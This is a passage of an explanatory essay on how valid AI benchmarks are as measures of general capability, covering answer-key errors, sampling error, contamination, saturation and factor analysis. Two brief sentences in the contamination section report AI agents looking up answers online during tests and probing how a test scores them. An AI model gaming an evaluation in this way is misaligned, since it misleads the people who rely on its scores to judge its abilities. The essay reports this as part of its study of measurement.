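# Benchmarks as Measures of General AI Capability: What They Show and How Far They Are Valid

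## What a benchmark score is and what would make it valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish a percentage or a rank. Many people then treat the number as evidence that the model can reason, knows medicine, or is broadly capable. Benchmarks now include school exams, visual puzzles, drawing prompts, and pieces of paid work. It is often unclear how far a score supports these broader claims.

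Benchmarking began as a retreat from claims about general capability. By the late 1980s, the US defense research agency DARPA had funded years of research on machine intelligence that had not delivered what it promised. It adopted the Common Task Framework, which gave researchers public data for one narrow problem and tested their systems on data they had never seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount this history in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* and find it ironic that researchers now use benchmark scores to make claims about general capability again.

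### The parts of a benchmark

Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. The philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives a simple one: continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A scoring rule assigns the answer 21 an error of 0 and every other answer an error of 1. The benchmark's result is the average over all *n* items,

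$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to item *i*, $y_i$ is the answer in the key, and $\ell$ is the error for that pair. A score of 82% correct is an average error of 0.18.

The scoring rule deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, long counted a model as right if the correct label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as right, while a list of two other schnauzer breeds, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign counts as wrong, even if the photograph shows a dog sitting in a street.

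The remaining part is the harness, the software that sets a model's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. A model may do much worse on the same items with one attempt and no calculator than with five attempts and a programming environment. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a gap between two published scores may come from a difference in either.

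### From "82% correct" to "broadly capable"

If a model answers 82% of 500 reasoning problems correctly, that score describes only its answers to those 500 problems. Freiesleben and Zezulka represent any further inference as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*, and bolder inferences need more assumptions.

The most modest inference is that the model would also get about 82% on fresh problems of the same kind. This assumes that the items are independent of the model, that they are a random sample of problems of that kind, and that there are enough of them. Only the number of items is easy to check. With 500 items, the margin of error at the 95% confidence level is about 3 percentage points either way; with 100 items, it is between 7 and 8. Contamination, meaning that test items or close copies were in the model's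 training data, breaks the assumption of independence. It can raise a score by any amount, and the margin of error does not account for it.

The next inference, to other reasoning benchmarks, assumes that performance holds up when the source of the problems, their format or the scoring rule changes. The best evidence on this comes from image classification. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Later image datasets showed the same pattern, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how good any of them is. We can't assume that reasoning benchmarks behave similarly, but if they do, it is safer to conclude from a score of 82% that a model is better than one that scored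 70% than to conclude that it solves 82% of reasoning problems.

The claim that the model is *good at reasoning* needs more than statistics to support it. It assumes that the problems capture what people mean by reasoning and cover its main varieties, and that the scoring rule rewards reasoning rather than some shortcut. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) notes that benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, indirectly measure abstract things for which no definite metric exists. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish a loose background concept ("reasoning"), a systematized concept that defines what the word covers, the measuring instrument, and the measurements it produces. They observe that machine-learning researchers tend to make the mistake of going straight from the loose concept to the instrument. Without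 a definition of reasoning, nobody can tell whether 500 logic puzzles are a fair sample of it or only of logic puzzles.

The last step, to *broadly capable*, assumes that strength in reasoning comes with other strengths. People often assume this about each other, with some justification, since human abilities tend to go together. Freiesleben warns that they do the same with machines. When they hear that a model reasons well, they infer the related abilities they would expect in a person. He also cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a combination that the usual theory of human abilities does not predict.

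Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the educational measurement theorist Michael Kane, compare the steps in this chain to the spans of a bridge. One failed step can undermine the conclusion however sound the others are, so it makes sense to check the weakest step first. For most claims of broad capability, that will be one of the last two.

### Three meanings of general capability

The last step is difficult partly because people use "general capability" to mean at least three things. One is breadth, or success at many different tasks. Another is learning efficiency, the ability to master unfamiliar tasks from little experience, which is roughly how the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence. The third is a general factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what many test scores have in common.

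These do not always occur together. A system whose developers trained it separately for a thousand jobs might do all of them well and still be very bad at learning another. A system that learns quickly but has had no exposure to chemistry will fail a chemistry exam. The general factor describes a group of models rather than a single model. It appears when the models that do better on one test also tend to do better on the others, which can happen even if every model fails most of the items. If every model passed everything, breadth would be at its greatest, but no factor could appear because the scores would not vary.

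So the 82% score supports some claims better than others. It is weak evidence of breadth because the test covers only one area. It is evidence of learning efficiency only if the problems were new to the model and the testers know how much relevant practice the model had had. The score alone cannot show that there is a general factor, because finding one requires the scores of many models on many tests. But if researchers have already found a general factor among comparable models, a high score on one test is a reason to expect above-average scores on the others.

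### Construct validity

Psychologists faced these problems long before AI developers did. In their terms, a construct is an ability that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that ability. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in their classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, that testers need construct validity whenever no single outcome or agreed list of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure.

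A driving theory test can illustrate three kinds of validity. Candidates answer multiple-choice questions about signs, stopping distances and right of way, and the construct is knowledge of how to drive safely. The test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same construct, such as an examiner's spoken questions. Discriminant validity means that tests of different constructs agree less than tests of the same one. If theory scores correlated with reading scores as strongly as with results from the examiner's questions, the theory test might be measuring literacy. Predictive validity means that a score predicts something outside the test, such as the number of collisions in a driver's first year. A test can have predictive validity without the other two. Theory scores might predict collisions merely because cautious people study harder, which would be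 good enough for an insurer estimating risk but not for an instructor assessing knowledge.

Cronbach and Meehl gave an invented example in which a "test X" correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 is none.) Someone can use the test to predict sweating without deciding what it measures. But anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety must rule out the rival explanation that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then add that test X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, which supports the anxiety interpretation. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes the ambition interpretation hard to defend.

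They also showed how such figures can put rough bounds on validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, squaring gives a tentative lower bound of 36% on the share of variation due to creativity. That share is then between 36% and 84%. The range is wide, but the makers of most benchmarks could not offer even that. Giving a range also treats validity as a matter of degree, whereas people commonly ask only whether a test "is valid".

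One of their remarks on coaching applies almost unchanged to AI. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the test score, the test still tracks intellectual functioning, but if it raises only the score, the test has poor validity for that purpose. Training a model on problems that resemble a benchmark's is coaching in this sense, and we can judge it by checking whether the model also improves on other tasks.

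### Three accounts of what validity is

Agreement on these checks leaves open what they are checks *of*. Freiesleben compares three answers.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a system of laws that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be merely statistical. A test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Testers may also learn what they are measuring as they go. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychologist finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and verbal similarities correlate, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block-building test with mimed instructions turns out to correlate with them too, so the psychologist has to give up the verbal definition.

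Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to the use people make of a test rather than to the test itself. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane describes validating a score as laying out the argument from the test responses to the proposed interpretation or decision, then judging whether its assumptions are plausible. For example, a driving theory test might be a valid basis for issuing a learner's permit but a poor one for hiring a bus driver.

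Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought that both approaches overcomplicated validity. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Shoe size predicts reading skill among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but it is not a valid test of reading, since reading skill does not affect shoe size.

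Freiesleben prefers the network for language models. He argues that the causal account requires researchers to show that reasoning exists inside a model as a real attribute, which they are far from being able to do. Research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly identified narrow things, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a procedure for addition. He thinks it would be too strict to stop talking about capabilities until the evidence arrives, since such talk helps people describe and predict what models do. He also objects that Messick and Kane tell researchers how to defend an inference about "reasoning" but give them little help in working out what reasoning is. Researchers can use a network to define it. A network is also easier to build for models than for people, because a model can take fifty tests and few human volunteers will.

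He would have researchers draw the network before writing any test items. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. They would then check whether that score correlates with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

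When the data disagree with the network, the benchmark may be bad or the theory may be wrong about machines, and the scores alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually blame the benchmark first, because benchmark design is so immature. But the test is weak if researchers can always revise the network afterwards, and *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity* lists such revision among the practices that leave validation studies with little evidential value. Researchers can avoid this problem by committing to the expected correlations in advance.

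The rival accounts also have merits. Borsboom and colleagues' condition explains most directly why contamination matters. If answers to several reasoning benchmarks leaked into the training data, a model's scores on them might agree closely because it had memorized the answers. The network account can exclude this case too, but only by adding a separate rule that test items be independent of the test-taker. Kane's approach best suits people who have to act on a score, such as a hospital choosing a system. Freiesleben himself reports the view that the three accounts are complementary, and he grants that a match between network and data does not prove a common cause. The match is still a necessary condition, because a real common cause would produce systematic correlations. For claims about current models, it therefore seems right to look first for the predicted pattern of scores, which anyone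 can check now, and to hold claims about inner abilities to the higher standard of proving a cause.

### Necessary, sufficient and indicator tasks

Passing a task is *necessary* for a capability if every system with the capability would pass, so one fair failure shows that a system lacks it. Passing is *sufficient* if no system without the capability could pass, so one fair pass shows that a system has it. Passing is only an *indicator* if systems with the capability pass more often than others, but some of them fail and some systems without it pass.

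Seeing the road is necessary for driving a car safely by hand. Years of driving without incident, in all weathers and in heavy traffic, are close to sufficient. Passing the theory test is an indicator of the skill. The law may require a pass for a license, but that doesn't make it a necessary part of the skill, since plenty of good drivers would probably fail the test tomorrow if they took it without revising.

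Most benchmark items are indicators because constructs are related to behavior only probabilistically. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that people who possess an attribute will act in a certain way in a certain situation "with a stated probability". As an invented example, suppose that 90% of broadly capable systems and 30% of other systems can do a certain task, and that an observer initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be either. If it passes, the probability that it is broadly capable rises from 50% to 75%. If it fails, the probability drops to 12.5%, which is a larger change but still doesn't rule out broad capability.

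Whether a model must succeed at a particular task for a claim about its ability to be true depends on the wording of the claim. A single failure disproves the claim that a model "can do every routine office task", but not the claim that it "can do most routine office tasks". People who argue over an embarrassing failure by a strong model are often defending different claims.

Psychologists can also come to trust an established test over the everyday judgments that first supported it. They originally valued Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, if a child scored an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score, provided the testing was sound, and look for what was interfering with the child's schoolwork. They trusted the scale because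 it had been validated over decades. Few benchmarks have a comparable record, so when a model with excellent scores fails at something a child can do, the fault may well lie in the benchmark.

The strength of several indicators together depends on how different they are as well as how many there are. Passing ten unrelated tasks can be strong evidence even if each pass is weak evidence alone, but passing ten puzzles that can all be solved with the same trick is little more evidence than passing one.

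## How benchmarks are checked, and what the checks find

Few makers of language model benchmarks do much of this validation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found weaknesses in almost all of them.

The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers, dropped any that did not introduce a new benchmark of language model ability, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one they kept. The questions covered what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers, and what its makers claimed.

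Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the construct they meant to measure, but about half of the constructs, such as "harmlessness", were contested. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the others, readers can't easily tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though the bar was low, since arguing that the tasks resembled real ones was enough. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those of similar benchmarks, the minimum needed to show convergent validity. The reviewers also counted 31.2% as making a comparison to a more realistic setting, but in most of these cases only because they judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. Only 23 papers compared their scores with results from a setting closer to real use.

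Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what the benchmark is meant to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose items that represent the whole task, admit the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, study the errors that models make, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Some of these steps are easy to get wrong. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model that does well on them may still struggle with awkward numbers. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, a model can reason correctly but make an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression and having the scoring software evaluate it.

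The review's data do not show that many benchmarks are "largely useless", although *The Benchmark Trap* cites it in support of that view. The reviewers recorded what papers reported, and a paper that gives no evidence of validity may still describe a good test. Their coding was also fairly inconsistent. When pairs of reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most widely cited.

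### Bad items and wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers per problem, and removed the unfair ones.

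Many unfair problems got through anyway, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company took 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and gave each to at least six engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the description didn't. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so working solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

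We can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI only audited problems that its model often failed. But it does give a minimum of 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left almost no room for improvement.

To estimate a benchmark's overall error rate, its maker has to re-mark a random sample of items. If experts answer 100 random items without seeing the key, and the key is wrong on 6, the best estimate is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 12%. Re-marking a sample is worth doing even when specialists wrote the questions, since reviewers have found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

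It takes less work to find suspect items by looking at those that several strong models all miss. *VeRA* (2026) applies this method to the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 38 and GPT-5 missed 44, and 28 of these were the same problems. If the misses had been independent, the overlap would have been about one. Some extra overlap is expected because both models are more likely to miss the harder problems, but on rewritten versions of the problems the overlap fell to 10 and both models' scores rose. If the models had been relying on memorized answers, their scores would have fallen. Many of the 28 problems were probably badly worded or had the wrong answer in the key.

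Faults can also inflate scores. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found that many were not good enough to merge. An audit that covers only failed solutions will miss these faults, so benchmark makers should also recheck some that passed.

Human baselines reveal some of the same problems. If qualified people with plenty of time get an item wrong, or can't agree on the answer, the item should be rechecked. A baseline also makes a score easier to interpret, if the benchmark's makers describe who took the test and what tools they had. In Bean and colleagues' review, 32.4% of the benchmarks had a human baseline.

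### Sampling error

Suppose that the key is perfect and a model gets 80% of 200 items right. If the items are a random sample of some larger set of possible items, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.028.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 percentage points, so the model's success rate on the larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it requires four times as many items.

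Now suppose that a second model gets 75% on the same 200 items. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin on the difference between them is 8.2 points, and a lead of 5 points means little. But both models took the same test, so we can look at the items on which they disagree. If the first model alone solved $b$ items, the second alone solved $c$, and there are $n$ items in total, the standard error of the difference is

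$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With $b = 40$ and $c = 30$, the margin is still 8.2 points. With $b = 15$ and $c = 5$, the lead is also 10 items, but the margin drops to 4.3 points, so the lead is probably real. Anyone can do this calculation if the maker publishes results item by item.

A model may also do better on one run than on the next. DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 coding tasks, runs every agent on the full set four times, and Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, records the run-to-run confidence interval with the score. This interval is useful, but it covers only the variation between runs on those 113 tasks. The agent might have scored higher or lower on a different 113 tasks, and a different harness might have changed the score by more than either the choice of tasks or the variation between runs.

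### Contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched several public collections of training text and found that one of them contained 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that almost every developer has used. But outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, and a search for matching text will miss a reworded question. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) notes that developers try to remove exact copies of test items, but that reworded copies are extremely hard to detect.

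Writing new items that match the old ones avoids both problems. If a model does much worse on the new items, it has probably learned something specific to the old ones. But it is difficult to make sure the new items aren't harder.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write new problems in the style of GSM8K, and matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts. They asked other people to pick out the new problem from a set of five, and 21.83% of the choices were correct, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Two language models from before GSM8K's release did about equally well on both sets. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

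Some models still did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The models with the largest drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the original problems, which suggests they had partly memorized it. But even these models could solve problems they hadn't memorized. The score of Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. The scores of the strongest models of the time hardly dropped at all. Their developers may have been more careful with training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems without having seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in the Mistral family without a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models.

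The same approach works for any task where a tester can write a close equivalent, including drawing prompts such as the well-known pelican on a bicycle. Writing equivalents of large coding tasks from scratch takes a lot of work, so Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised existing ones. They reworded the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified, renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and rewrote the parts around each bug without changing how they behaved. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The share of problems solved fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points across the four models they tested. They tested renaming separately on three of the models, and it accounted for most of the drop in two and all of it in the third.

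Odd names might just make code harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 problems that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memorization account, but only weakly. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. The same reduction here would be four or five problems, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

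Testers can also try to get a model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Solving a faulty problem can also suggest that a model has seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one included a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for, along with the software version that introduced it.

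The most blatant case so far is from November 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write out the next test questions in order, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" as "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Only exact copies of a question and its answer counted, so the matches are hard to explain except by training on the test. However, a model could have been trained on the test without reproducing any of it.

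Testers can check for signs that a model has already seen a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the options and asking the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three frontier models did this more successfully on existing benchmarks than on newly generated questions. A correct answer doesn't prove exposure, however, because some options follow patterns that a model can guess.

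*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that none of these methods detects every type of contamination, and that a benchmark that is clean today may be in the next model's training data. Agents with web access can also find the answers during a test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls search-time contamination.

The obvious defense is to keep the items private. Zhang and colleagues did this, and promised to publish the items by June 2025 or once three unrelated open models had reached 95%, whichever came first. But outsiders can't check the answer key of a private benchmark, and to test a commercial model, the testers still have to send the questions to the company that runs it.

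Agents may also try to find out how a test scores them, as VentureBeat reported from an audit of coding benchmarks. When they do, a high score is weaker evidence of ability.

### Saturation

A benchmark with good items and no leaks can still stop being useful if the top models all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* to find out how often this happens. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. They didn't define saturation by human performance, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and partly because models can all exceed the human score and still differ from each other.

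To measure saturation, they took the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best $s_5$, and divided it by its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (0.7 or more), and 14 of those had very high saturation (0.9 or more).

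These counts depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of items in place of the number itself, so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items wouldn't dominate. If a benchmark has 400 items, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 92%, their method treats it as having 20 items. This gives an index of 0.86, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With all 400 items, the index is 0.05. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but the order from most to least saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so a benchmark where the top five models all scored 30% would count as saturated too. The study is therefore much better evidence about which benchmarks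 are the most saturated than about how many are saturated.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though a difference this small could be chance. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, since more items mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference to saturation.

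Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that private test sets don't prevent saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to say much. Even if the conclusion is right, a private set may be worth having because it protects against contamination. When scores on a saturated benchmark aren't inflated by contamination, they at least show that the models can do the task.

### Can a flawed benchmark still rank models correctly?

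One could reply that we mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and that a flawed test can still rank them correctly. In the ImageNet replications, for example, scores fell on the new images but the models' ranking stayed largely the same.

The reply works when the flaws affect every model about equally. Suppose the key is wrong on a random 10% of items, and no model ever gives the key's wrong answer. Models that would have scored 90% and 80% with a correct key will score 81% and 72%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the order is the same.

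Contamination usually affects some models more than others, and it can cause errors in the answer key to favor some models too. When the key is wrong, a model that has seen it can get credit for matching it, while a model that hasn't seen it is marked wrong for a correct answer. OpenAI found evidence of this in SWE-bench Verified, where models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its unfair tests.

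Several of the studies above allow a direct check, because they scored the same models before and after changing the test or removing credit for leaked items.

| Source | Change | Scores before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Disguised the code | DeepSeek-v4-Flash 72.8, GPT-5.4-mini 46.8, GPT 5.1 44.6 | 66.8, 35.6, 36.2 |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Altered 89 coding tasks | Kimi-K3.1-Pro 83.8, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 75.8 | 68.0, 62.5 |
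| *VeRA* | Rewrote GSM8K problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.12, GPT-5 96.66 | 98.56, 98.56 |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | Gave no credit for leaked items | ERNIE 85.17, MiMo 80.01, Hy3 79.86, DeepSeek 77.95 | 68.55, 75.03, 78.55, 76.48 |

The large gaps in the first two rows remained, but small gaps closed or reversed. DeepSeek-v4-Flash stayed far ahead of the two GPT models, and Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash even though both scores fell by more than 13 points. The two GPT models, which had been 2.2 points apart, swapped places, and the tiny difference between Gemini and GPT-5 disappeared. Sampling error alone could explain both changes, so the original order was weak evidence of which model in each pair was better.

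The last row is different because ERNIE led by more than 5 points and fell to last place. This adjustment is harsh, since it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't seen it before. If the researchers found all the leaks, ERNIE's score without them would be between 68.55 and 85.17, which could put it anywhere from first to last. So a ranking is believable when the gap is well outside the margin of error and there is no sign that one model has seen much more of the test than the others.

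Even a clear and genuine lead on a benchmark ranks models only on what its items measure. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the benchmark's problems and found that most were simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects. A model with such a lead on SWE-bench Verified is probably better at fixing that sort of bug, but it might not be any better at designing a new program.

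## Whether scores on different benchmarks reflect one general ability

Some researchers think no benchmark can measure general ability, however good its items are. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares a benchmark meant to do this to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Grover walks through a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, then finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

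A finite sample can represent something much larger, as when a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people represents a country. The stronger part of Raji and colleagues' argument is that nobody chose the tasks in "general" benchmarks at random. GLUE, a benchmark of general language understanding, began with an informal survey of colleagues that produced 30 proposals. Tasks were then dropped for reasons such as licensing problems, complicated formats, or too little room for models to improve. The final benchmark had two tasks on single sentences, three on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. ImageNet has a similar problem, since about 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

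Adding more tasks wouldn't fix this, because there is no list of all abilities from which to draw a random sample. Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for specific, well-defined tasks and study broad abilities in other ways, such as by analyzing a system's errors or removing its parts one at a time.

If scores on very different tests rise and fall together, a few tests can give us some information about many others, even if nobody sampled them properly. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math benchmarks, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that all 15 correlations among six well-known benchmarks were positive, but the correlation between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was only 0.04.

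In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different tests were all positively correlated, and he proposed a general factor to explain this. Psychologists call such a pattern a positive manifold. Researchers now apply factor analysis, which grew out of his work, to AI models' scores.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that they can compare percentages with other kinds of score. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, which gives 66 correlations for twelve benchmarks.

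Next, they look for a small number of unobserved quantities that could have produced those correlations. With one factor, the model is

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, and $f_i$ is the model's position on the factor. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. The remainder $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything specific to that benchmark, such as an odd answer format or a skill that no other benchmark tests.

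If the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For example, benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this one-factor model with the opposite extreme, in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and all the correlations are zero, and calls that extreme the naive assumption of many leaderboards. Researchers can fit models between the two extremes by adding a term for each additional factor.

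Suppose that twelve benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.79. Each then has a loading of $\sqrt{0.79} \approx 0.89$, and the factor accounts for 79% of the variance in each benchmark. Researchers usually also report the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the scores can have, provided that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Here the best weights are equal, and the first eigenvalue is

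$$1 + 11 \times 0.79 = 9.69.$$

Each benchmark contributes 1 to the total variance of 12, so the first eigenvalue accounts for 81% of it. The other eleven eigenvalues are 0.21 each.

The figure is 81% rather than 79% because a weighted sum of scores includes a little of each benchmark's variance that is not shared with the others. Principal component analysis uses such sums to describe all of the variance, while factor analysis models only the variance that benchmarks share. The difference is small here but can be large. With three benchmarks that correlate at 0.30, the first component accounts for 53% of the variance and the shared factor for only 30%. Percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

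### How many factors to keep

Twelve benchmarks give twelve eigenvalues, and researchers need a rule for which ones to treat as factors. Kaiser's rule is to keep those above 1, because a factor should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. Researchers can also plot the eigenvalues in order of size and stop where the curve levels off. In parallel analysis, they generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance would usually produce. Chance correlations are larger in small samples, so researchers may keep one factor when they have 100 models and several when they have 4,000.

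The number of factors found varies widely between studies. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and 10 benchmarks and kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) used Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance explained, and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

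These rules can also miss a real division between abilities. Six math benchmarks and six coding benchmarks with the correlations that Epoch AI found (0.79 within each group and 0.68 between the groups) would have a first eigenvalue of 9.03. The second eigenvalue, which reflects the difference between math and coding, would be 0.87. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would both discard it, no matter how many models the researcher tested. So when a study keeps only one factor, there may still be a second that is too small for the rule to detect.

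### Early studies of language models

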